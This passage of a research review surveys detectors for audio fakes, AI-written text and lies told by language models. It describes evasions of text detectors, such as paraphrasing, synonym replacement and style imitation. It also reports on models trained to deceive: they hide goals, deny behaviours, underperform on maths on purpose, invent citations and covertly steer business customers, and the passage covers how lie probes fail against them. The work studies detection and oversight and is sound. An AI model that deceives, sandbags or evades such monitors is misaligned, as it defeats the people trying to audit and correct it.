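The retrained detector would also need to keep catching older fakes. The ASVspoof organisers tested four of the five best open-rules entries on earlier collections. The entries' error rates were 3% to 4% on ASVspoof 5 but 10% to 27% on the challenges from 2015 to 2021, even though those fakes came from older technology. Adding older training data helped only a little. When the organisers trained another detector on different combinations of three ASVspoof collections, its average error rate across 14 test sets never fell below 11%. A forger whose fakes are caught when made with the latest voice-cloning software can go back to an older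 program.

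## AI-written text

Pasted text has no sensor noise or compression artefacts, so a detector can use little besides the choice and order of words. Rewriting the text can remove evidence, much as compression does when a picture is reposted. Rewriting also makes it harder to say what counts as a fake, because people often ask a model to rewrite their own work.

### Predictability and trained classifiers

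Chatbots mostly produce tokens (words or parts of words) that language models rate as likely, while people more often write something unexpected. A detector can therefore run a suspect text through a language model and measure how predictable it is. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\bigl(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\bigr)^{-1/T}$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability the model assigned to a token, given the tokens before it. If the model assigned each token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. A lower value means the text is more predictable.

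Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, compared people's answers to a set of questions with ChatGPT's. The median perplexity under GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model, was 44 for people's answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. Across five scoring models and two collections of answers, perplexity alone distinguished the two sources with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.93. The method needs no training on AI text, and the scoring model does not have to be the generator.

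Many tests include two refinements, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. Fast-DetectGPT estimates how much less likely a text would become if a few of its words were changed, because most changes to AI text make it less likely. Binoculars uses two language models and divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions are according to the other. This adjusts for subjects on which almost any text would look unusual.

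People can write predictable text too. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) cites earlier research in which detectors flagged more than 60% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, possibly because text with a smaller vocabulary is easier to predict.

The other main method is to train a classifier on labelled examples of human and AI text. Baidya and colleagues trained five classifiers, and each had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on new text from the same collection. Unseen generators alone reduced performance only slightly. A RoBERTa classifier trained only on ChatGPT's answers had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 on answers from five other models, as long as the questions came from the same collection.

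Changing the kind of text could reduce performance much more. Another of the five, DeBERTa, had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.61 on casual explanations from Reddit, whichever model had written the AI versions. It gave the human explanations an average score of 0.85 out of 1, so at an ordinary threshold it would have wrongly flagged most of them as AI-written.

### Independent tests of commercial detectors

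Companies that sell detectors can keep retraining them on new kinds of text and new generators. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and on matching passages from four models then in wide use. The lowest AUROC for any combination of genre and model was 0.9979 for Pangram, 0.984 for Originality.ai and 0.960 for GPTZero.

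They also tested an open-source RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, and on news it was below 0.5 for all four models. Old detectors commonly fail on new generators in this way. BFI's summary of the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), says that open-source detection flagged up to 78% of human text.

A newer test by the research group Epoch AI used detector versions available in June 2026. It included 495 human passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages. They wrote half from a basic prompt and half after being shown five passages by an author and told to imitate that author's style. The table gives error rates in percent.

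| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, flagged as AI | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AI with a basic prompt, missed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI imitating an author, missed | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| AI imitating a scientist, missed | 25 | 24 | 29 |

These are strong results for ordinary chatbot text. With no false alarms in 495 passages, the underlying rate is probably below about 0.7%, though the passages are not fully independent because each author supplied five. Imitation is a modest form of evasion that requires no access to the detector, yet Pangram missed 16 of the 33 science passages in which Gemini imitated an author. Epoch AI did not count verdicts of "mixed" as detections. Counting them would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

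Neither study shows how well the products would work on an unseen generator, because outsiders do not know which models' output the companies used for training. The human passages were also published online, where developers could have collected them for training.

Pangram raised no false alarms in a small test on the kind of writing that usually goes unpublished. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a teacher ran 278 student responses from before ChatGPT's launch through Pangram, which rated all of them human. In later terms, it rated between 6% and 42% of the sampled responses as AI or mixed. If those figures are roughly right, AI text is far more common in coursework than morphs are in passport applications, so a much larger share of alarms will be correct for coursework than for passport photos.

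### Text from base models

To make a chatbot, developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human text. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. This second stage is called post-training. Nearly everyone uses post-trained models, and so do most tests of detectors.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, gave models the first sentence of a passage and had them continue it. They then scored only the continuation with GPTZero and Pangram. After openings written by people, the average probability that the text was human was as follows, in percent:

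| Generator | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base model | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned to follow instructions | 30.3 | 17.1 |

The two versions have the same size, design, and initial training. Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with another model, Qwen3-8B, and with AI-written openings. After they trained the instruction-tuned models further on ordinary web text, the detectors' human scores rose, closing much of the gap.

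The detectors therefore seem to rely heavily on traces of post-training rather than on features common to all machine-written text. Post-training affects the length, formatting and tone of a model's answers, which gives a classifier many differences to learn. Base models have had no such training, and their output follows the patterns of human writing more closely.

This would also explain why text detectors often work well on new chatbots. The five unseen generators in the test by Baidya and colleagues had all been tuned to follow instructions, so they probably shared many of ChatGPT's habits. A detector can do well on many new chatbots and still miss text from a model trained differently. Shill and Nandi found the same weakness in Binoculars, which is not a trained classifier. Its AUROC was 1.000 on ChatGPT's text but 0.430 on text sampled from MPT, an older base model.

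Missing base-model text matters little in practice for now, since base models are poor at following instructions and few people write essays with them. The companies may have included little of this text in their training data, in which case adding more could help. Xu and colleagues leave open whether current methods can reliably identify it, and they tested only two fairly small models in this way.

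### Human text that a model has rewritten

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, collected 1,800 human texts, including news articles and stories, and used four open models to make three versions of each. In the first, the model wrote a new text on the same topic. In the second, it rewrote its own text. In the third, it rewrote the human original, with instructions to keep the meaning and change the wording and sentence structure where possible. The table gives the percentage of texts that each detector flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate on the human originals.

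| Detector | Written by a model | Written and rewritten by a model | Written by a person, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2 | 78.3 | 30.8 |
| Binoculars | 93.5 | 83.0 | 15.1 |
| RADAR | 66.8 | 64.6 | 12.2 |

RADAR is a classifier trained to withstand paraphrasing. Two older trained classifiers flagged less than 3% of every kind of text.

Having a model rewrite AI text does not hide it from detectors very well, but the same detectors miss most human text that a model has rewritten. Perrone and Romano warn that the models changed the human texts much more than their own, with average word-level edit distances of 0.60 and 0.35 (0 means no change). The rewritten AI texts came entirely from models, but the rewritten human texts must still contain some human wording, and the detectors may partly be responding to that mixture. All four models were also small, with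 at most 9 billion parameters.

Whether the low figures in the last column are a failure depends on what the detector is for. They are a failure for a magazine that wants to know whether a contributor chose the words, since these texts are largely AI-written and the detectors miss most of them. But if a university wants to know whether a student did the research and worked out the argument, every flag is a false accusation, because the student did both. The text alone cannot show how much of the work someone did, because two people could submit nearly the same wording after doing very different amounts.

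Some researchers count human texts rewritten by software as AI-written, while others count them as human. Binoculars flagged 15% of the rewritten human texts in the ARB test, which Perrone and Romano treat as a miss rate of 85%. In Shill and Nandi's tests, it flagged 14% of human texts reworded by a paraphrasing program, which they treat as a false-alarm rate of 14%. Binoculars flagged a similar share in both cases, although the texts and rewriting software differed.

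A single yes-or-no label doesn't suit these cases. One alternative is to estimate how much AI has changed a text. Pangram describes training a newer version of its detector on human texts that AI had edited to different degrees, with a score of 0 for fully human text and 1 for fully generated text. Readers can at least compare such a score with an institution's rules, but it is harder to estimate accurately than a yes-or-no label. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test on 81 essays suggesting that the detector Turnitin may overstate light AI use and understate heavy use.

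Text can also look very artificial to a person while its statistics seem normal. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used 92 passages of human prose from US federal agencies, each paired with a version that a model had written in stereotypical AI style, with long sentences, abstract nouns and openings such as "Furthermore". Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of only 0.54 and 0.57. On the versions written by 2026 models, both were below 0.40, so they tended to rate the human originals as more artificial than the AI versions.

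Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to a list of options, did much better when asked who had produced each text, with an AUROC of 0.94. But at a threshold of 0.5, it labeled 24% of the human originals as AI. At a different threshold, it would have mislabeled only 5% of them and still caught 73% of the AI versions, but finding that threshold required using the test texts.

### When rewriting makes AI text easier to detect

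Baidya and colleagues also had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite AI answers to make them sound more human. After light rewriting, the AUROC rose in nine of ten combinations of classifier and collection. BERT's rose from 0.953 to 0.995 on the Reddit questions, for example. Baidya and colleagues write that the increase occurred "without exception", but in their table DistilBERT's AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.951 on the other collection.

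The researchers attribute this to the small model adding its own marks to those already in the text. Heavier rewriting, which removed formal transitions and allowed minor grammatical errors, lowered the AUROC below its original value in eight of the ten cases. DistilBERT's catch rate on one collection fell from 99.5% to 67.5%.

These results are compatible with the low catch rates for rewritten human text in the ARB test, because Baidya and colleagues started with AI text. They differ somewhat from ARB's results for rewritten AI text, which became a little harder to catch. The two tests used different detectors, rewriting models and measures. AUROC can improve while a detector catches fewer fakes at a strict threshold. When Shill and Nandi ran AI text through the paraphrasing program DIPPER, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.93, but its catch rate at the threshold set for 1% false alarms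 fell from 74% to 68%.

Shill and Nandi argue that much of the apparent improvement in such tests comes from altering only the AI text. A detector that responds to the paraphrasing program will separate paraphrased AI text from untouched human text very well, but it will also flag people who use the same program. When Shill and Nandi paraphrased both the AI and the human text, Binoculars' AUROC was 0.81, lower than before any paraphrasing. They also tried many other alterations on nine detectors and two collections of text. Altering only the AI text raised the AUROC in 39 of 162 cases. Altering both kinds of text produced no statistically significant gain in any case.

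The most extreme result came from inserting invisible characters into AI text, which raised the AUROC of a simple predictability detector from 0.75 to nearly 1. But the detector also flagged 98% of human texts that contained these characters. Stripping them out before scoring brought its false-alarm rate back to 1%. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' catch rate from 74% to 30%. This attack is harder to counter because no cleaning step can restore the original words. It affected the two trained classifiers much less, though they had caught less than a quarter of the AI texts to begin with.

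Testing a change on both human and AI text makes most sense when honest writers also make that change, for example by correcting grammar, translating a draft or pasting from a program that adds odd characters. For a trick that only evaders use, the important figures are the catch rate on altered AI text and the false-alarm rate on ordinary human text. Paraphrasing falls in between, and whether flagging a paraphrase of human text is an error again depends on the rules.

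### The overlap between human and machine text

Even an ideal detector could not completely separate human and machine writing if both sources sometimes produce the same texts. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) express this limit in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* using the total variation distance, or TV. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of possible texts, between the chance that a machine text falls in the set and the chance that a human text does. It is 0 if every text is as likely from one source as from the other, and 1 if the two sources never produce the same text.

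The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. Applying this at every threshold and adding up the area under the resulting curve gives

$$\text{AUROC}\le \frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

The limit is 0.68 (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02) for a TV of 0.2 and 0.875 (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125) for a TV of 0.5. The table also lists the highest possible catch rate at 1% false alarms and the lowest possible average of the two error rates. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives this lowest average as ½(1 − TV).

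| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest catch rate at 1% false alarms | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

A teacher who wanted to catch 90% of AI essays with 1% false alarms would therefore need a TV of at least 0.89.

The formula is not in dispute, but it doesn't determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as models get better at imitating people. There are too many possible texts to measure TV directly, so they sorted tokens into five groups and compared the patterns of groups in human text and in the output of four sizes of GPT-2. The estimated TV fell as the models grew.

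However, GPT-2 was a base model, while today's chatbots have had extensive post-training. By the same formula, a high AUROC requires a large TV. Pangram's lowest AUROC in the tests by Jabarian and Imas, 0.9979, implies a TV of at least about 0.93 for those passages, ignoring sampling error. So the more capable chatbots of 2025 were still easy to tell from people when they wrote in their usual style. Better imitation probably reduces TV, as the misses on imitated authors suggest, but developers have not been training chatbots mainly to write like a random person.

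Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has more than one text to judge, such as the many posts of a social media account. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between collections of posts grows towards 1 as the number of posts increases, even if it is small for a single post.

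Suppose a habit appears in 60% of a bot's posts and 40% of a person's, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) for one post is then 0.2, and flagging every post with the habit catches 60% of the bot's posts but wrongly flags 40% of the person's. With 25 posts from each account, flagging accounts that show the habit in at least 13 catches about 85% of bots and wrongly flags about 15% of people. With 101 posts and a cut-off of 51, it catches about 98% of bots and wrongly flags about 2% of people. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of posts needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples that number.

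The reply is convincing for a bot account but weaker for a single essay, because an essay's sentences are not independent and a person may have written some of them. *Who Wrote This?* points out that a longer text can contain more evidence, but the error need not approach zero without further assumptions about how human and machine texts differ. Length did matter in Shill and Nandi's tests, where cutting texts to 50 words reduced Fast-DetectGPT's catch rate from 72% to 32%, while RADAR flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts as AI-written.

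Both sides of this argument concern the best possible detector, which would know how likely a person and the machine each are to produce a given text. A real detector has to estimate those probabilities from examples, and it has none from an unseen generator. The high human scores for base-model text therefore do not prove that the text is undetectable. A detector trained on it might do much better, up to the limit set by the overlap between human and machine text.

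## Lies told by language models

A developer may want to know whether a chatbot's false answer is a lie or an honest mistake. The two can look identical in the text, so most lie detectors for language models use the numbers inside the model instead of its words.

Training could give a model a goal that its developer did not intend, and the model might deny having it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes two uses for a lie detector in such cases. An auditor could treat the detector's output as one piece of evidence among many. An auditor could also use it to support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence, but this would require a far more reliable detector.

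### What counts as a lie

A model lies when it states something that it believes to be false. On this definition, it need not intend to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer trains a model to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying, but it would produce the same text if it had come to believe the claim or had learned the sentence as a reflex.

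Researchers who make a morph know that it is one, but to label a lie they have to establish what the model believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept any of three kinds of evidence of belief: the conversation clearly states the fact, the model gives the true answer once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model did well in training that required learning the fact.

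Labeling a model's statement as a lie requires showing that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore include only lies that some method has exposed, much as WildAIGC-Bench includes only exposed fakes, and they omit any lies that leave no trace.

Mistaken labels are also common. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them believed their supposed lies were false. They also ran an automated check on one part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers, and it rejected the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies. The model may have thought some of these answers were right.

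### Four detectors

As a language model processes text, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

Here the *h*s are the activations at one layer, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that lies tend to score higher than honest answers. The detector averages the scores over the answer and flags it if the average is above a threshold.

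Cooney and colleagues tested two probes and two other detectors:

- **The Apollo probe** follows a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The training examples are statements of fact that follow an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Each statement stops before its last few words, so the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction instead of from whether the statement turns out to be true.
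- **The follow-up probe** uses one more question, "did you lie in the last message?", and scores the activations at the model's yes or no. The model may deny lying, but its activations could still differ from those behind an honest "no".
- **The answer-probability classifier** uses 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. For each question it takes the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", then classifies the resulting list of 50 numbers.
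- **The judge** is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the whole exchange, including the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, but not the system prompt, which might contain an instruction to lie. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

For the first three, the researchers set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

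### Prompted lies and trained lies

Most earlier evidence came from models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues built a broad test of this kind from trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. They then used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, by means ranging from direct instruction to pressure and role-play.

Across 31 open models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. Part of the judge's trend is probably due to more models writing out their reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that does not write out its reasoning, and at least 0.95 on most of the newer models.

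The researchers then trained 13 models to lie, each based on one of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. The models had seven hidden behaviours between them. Some assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Others made deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English, or invented citations when asked about AI safety. The team described each behaviour in a system prompt, collected the answers, and trained the model to produce them without the prompt.

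To check for the hidden belief, they kept only answers in which the model's reasoning clearly showed it. The training data had included that reasoning, so the models could have been repeating it without holding the belief, and they also gave some of the models unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use feminine endings when it translates the user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. The models with a gender secret acted on the belief in 60% of such tests for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

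The table gives median results for the three detectors that do not use the written reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answer-probability classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

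The paper describes the prompted figures as results on the same base models, but they differ from its individual results for the two Qwen models, which are 0.95 and 0.84 for the Apollo probe, 0.93 and 0.88 for the follow-up probe, and 0.76 and 0.80 for the classifier. The drop is large with either set of figures, though the follow-up probe's drop is larger with the individual results than with those in the table.

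Poorly placed thresholds explain part of the loss. If the Apollo probe's scores for lies and for honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, compared with the 0.52 it achieved. That would recover roughly half of the loss, but finding the threshold would require labelled lies from the model being tested.

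The judge reached 0.82 on the trained liars. Cooney and colleagues caution that this score partly reflects their test design, because they discarded every answer whose reasoning did not reveal the model's belief. A model that lied without mentioning it in its reasoning would be harder for the judge to catch. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which used misleading hints instead of lies, gives some idea of how often a model's reasoning leaves out what influenced its answer. A monitor that read only the final answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

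Cooney and colleagues tested whether the detectors failed because the lies came from training or because they were an unfamiliar kind of lie. They gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in its prompt. The Apollo probe and the answer-probability classifier scored only 0.50 and 0.51, so they could not handle this kind of lie even when the model had not been trained to tell it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained models probably comes from the training, at least for this secret.

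In the same study, Cooney and colleagues corrected an influential result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the calibration answers, instead of first averaging the scores within each answer as intended. When they averaged the scores first, the share of lies caught on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

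### Larger probes and identical words

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on some of the same models. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that contradicted a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. They then trained larger probes that use activations from six layers and from every token of the final question and answer.

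Hollinsworth and colleagues tested these probes on seven of the models the Institute had trained to lie and one they had trained themselves. Each model denied having a hidden goal, sometimes falsely and sometimes truthfully, and the researchers removed its reasoning. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for the maths model. The maths model's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of it underperforming. The researchers suggest that without such a reminder the model may not believe it has the goal.

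A much simpler method did equally well. After the model's denial, they asked it whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for their largest probe. Detecting these lies apparently does not require a complicated probe, at least on a recent model that is good at reporting on itself. Cooney and colleagues found Llama 3.3 70B much less reliable at this. In 17.5% to 20% of answers, it confessed to hidden behaviours it did not have.

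The researchers' own model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denied doing so, but behaved normally for users on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of the denials when free users asked about the same goal. Perhaps the model does not believe it has this goal while serving free users, in which case those denials are not lies. An auditor who tested only the free version would still miss the steering.

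The probes also did well on falsehoods that no researcher had planted. On politically sensitive questions, models developed in China sometimes repeat false official positions and sometimes answer truthfully. All four probe designs distinguished the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test was easier because it left out answers that were only partly false. An American model labeled the answers by reading them, so an outside judge could have caught these falsehoods without a probe.

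A probe can also score well by responding to particular words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied a part of Liars' Bench in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, including some that they can answer. One of the paper's detectors, built from the activations of a model playing characters who conceal or admit what they know, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on Llama 3.3 70B. It flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, so in effect it detected the phrase "I do not know". Its overall false-alarm rate stayed low only because just 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials.

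To remove this cue, the researchers kept only replies that consisted of exactly the same sentence, which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. Their three main role-play detectors then had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, which random sets of weights could match. They built another detector by comparing questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. Its AUROC was 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral, but it barely beat random weights on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies.

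Detectors still struggle to catch lies at low false-alarm rates. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, six detectors caught at most 47% of the lies on any of four models. A threshold set on one kind of data can also fail on another. In the same study, a probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on denials of hazardous knowledge but caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set on ordinary instructions.

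### Lies told in character

A language model can also say false things because it is playing someone who believes them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models 1,486 factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The first author reviewed the resulting 8,916 answers. The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, even if it fits the character's beliefs.

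Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. Most had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt, because every false answer followed a prompt to play a character and every true one followed the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the character's prompt, and the follow-up probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33. When they placed both after the assistant prompt instead, it was 0.99, so inserting an answer that the model had not written there does not by itself explain the fall.

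They then built three tests to find out which cues the probes had learned in place of truth. In each test, the false answer has a property that normally goes with honest answers:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that rewards wrong answers, and after 16 rounds a wrong answer is the more probable continuation.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
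- **Compliance.** The model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the false answer, "[11]", obeys it.

The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and a new one.

| Probe, by training data | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
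| Follow-up probe | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Role-play stories with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test on this model. The compliance test was the hardest, and all but one probe scored below 0.5 on it. The remaining probe's scores were reversed on the persona-belief test. The probes may have learned to detect rule-breaking, because the lies in their training data usually broke the general rule that an assistant should be honest.

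The new probe trains on simple true and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, if the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O and the instruction is to say "no", then "yes" counts as honest. These questions separate honesty from obedience, so perfect scores on the three tests are not surprising. The result with the shared character prompt is better evidence, because the training contained no such characters. Adding the new questions raised the AUROC with that prompt from 0.89 to 0.98.

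On two Gemma models, the new probe scored 0.90 and 0.99 with the shared prompt. It did worst on fictional characters, falling to 0.69 for a Harry Potter wizard on the older Gemma. Other misleading cues probably remain. On the newer Gemma, the follow-up probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 with the shared prompt.

The 0.17 is a failure only under the study's definition of a lie. A flat-earther who said that the Earth is round would be lying, and a probe that uses the question "did you lie?" during the role-play may be responding to the character's beliefs. A company that wants to stop false statements from reaching its users needs to measure lies against the assistant's beliefs. The right standard for finding hidden goals is less obvious, since a goal might belong to only one of the characters that a model can play.

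A probe can score far below 0.5 because of its training data, even when the model still represents the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes fitted only to contexts in which the model complied scored near zero on deceptive ones. Probes fitted to a mixture of both reached an AUROC of 1.000, even on a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely.

### One probe or many

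A single detector may be the wrong goal if lying takes many forms inside a model. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on a small Gemma model. The choice of honest and dishonest instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or the facts in the training statements. The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and concealment.

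Across ten datasets, a probe with generic instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen on separate data, had 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results, so some of the gain is luck. The probe that did best on half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. In a further test on artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases.

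One example from Natarajan and colleagues fits the compliance problem. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson admitted that the company had known about faulty software. The generic probe flagged this honest answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to lie outright did not. They suggest that the generic probe may classify telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

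In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture of the three, and tested them on four kinds of lie told by a Mistral model. The best training data depended on the test and the layer, and the mixture was never best. They propose using a set of specialised probes with a program that chooses among them. They did not test the differences for statistical significance, and they used only 1,000 examples from the collection that supplied the fabrications, exaggerations and omissions.

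Training a probe on several kinds of lie does not always hurt its performance. Hollinsworth and colleagues mixed 28 families of examples and got some of the best results on trained liars, though with far more data and larger probes. Cooney and colleagues trained a single Apollo-style probe on the more varied data from Natarajan's team. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others. This shows that variety alone does not improve a small probe. The experiment does not test whether specialised probes work better, because Cooney and colleagues did not match probes to kinds of lie.

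Specialised probes make most sense for a developer with a particular worry, such as a model hiding what it can do. Someone who does not know which lie to expect would have to run them all, and the false alarms would add up. Sixteen probes that each flag 1% of honest answers could together flag up to 16%, though the real figure would be lower because several of the probes that Natarajan and colleagues built tend to flag the same answers.

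### Prompted lies are not quite seen generators

The fall from prompted to trained lies looks much like the fall from familiar to unfamiliar morphing software, but the likeness has limits.

Cooney and colleagues trained a separate detector for every model, including each trained liar, so they tested the detectors on new lies but not on unfamiliar models. Using a probe built on one model to detect lies in another would be a closer test of unseen generators, but this normally cannot work because the models' activations differ in number and meaning. *Rift* (2026) gets around this by converting the activations of different models into a common form. A probe built on Qwen could then detect prompted lies in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, two other model families. An unfamiliar model may be less of an obstacle than an unfamiliar kind of lie, although this test did not include trained liars.

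A change in what prompts the lie may also reduce a detector's accuracy only slightly. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told without instruction, in situations that gave it a motive. Probes trained on the uninstructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on the instructed ones. Probes trained on the instructed lies reached at best 0.89 on the uninstructed ones, compared with 0.93 for probes trained and tested on uninstructed lies. Transfer was weaker in this direction, as it was in one direction between some morphing methods. These results come from one model, and another language model labelled the uninstructed lies.

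In the experiment with the gender secret, two of the three detectors failed on both prompted and trained lies, which also makes the distinction between the two less clear. A similar result for morph detectors would be that they missed a certain style of morph whichever program made it.

Nor did Cooney and colleagues put any model under pressure to evade the detectors, so their results do not cover an adaptive attacker.

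The biggest difference from morph detection is that the same text can be a lie from one model and true from another, whereas a morph is always a morph and leaves traces in the file. When two of the Institute's trained models deny the same hidden goal in the same words, one can be lying and the other telling the truth, so no detector trained only on the text could separate their answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues' largest probe separated such pairs with an AUROC of 0.995 in their clearest example, but it needed access to the models' activations, which outsiders do not have for most commercial chatbots.
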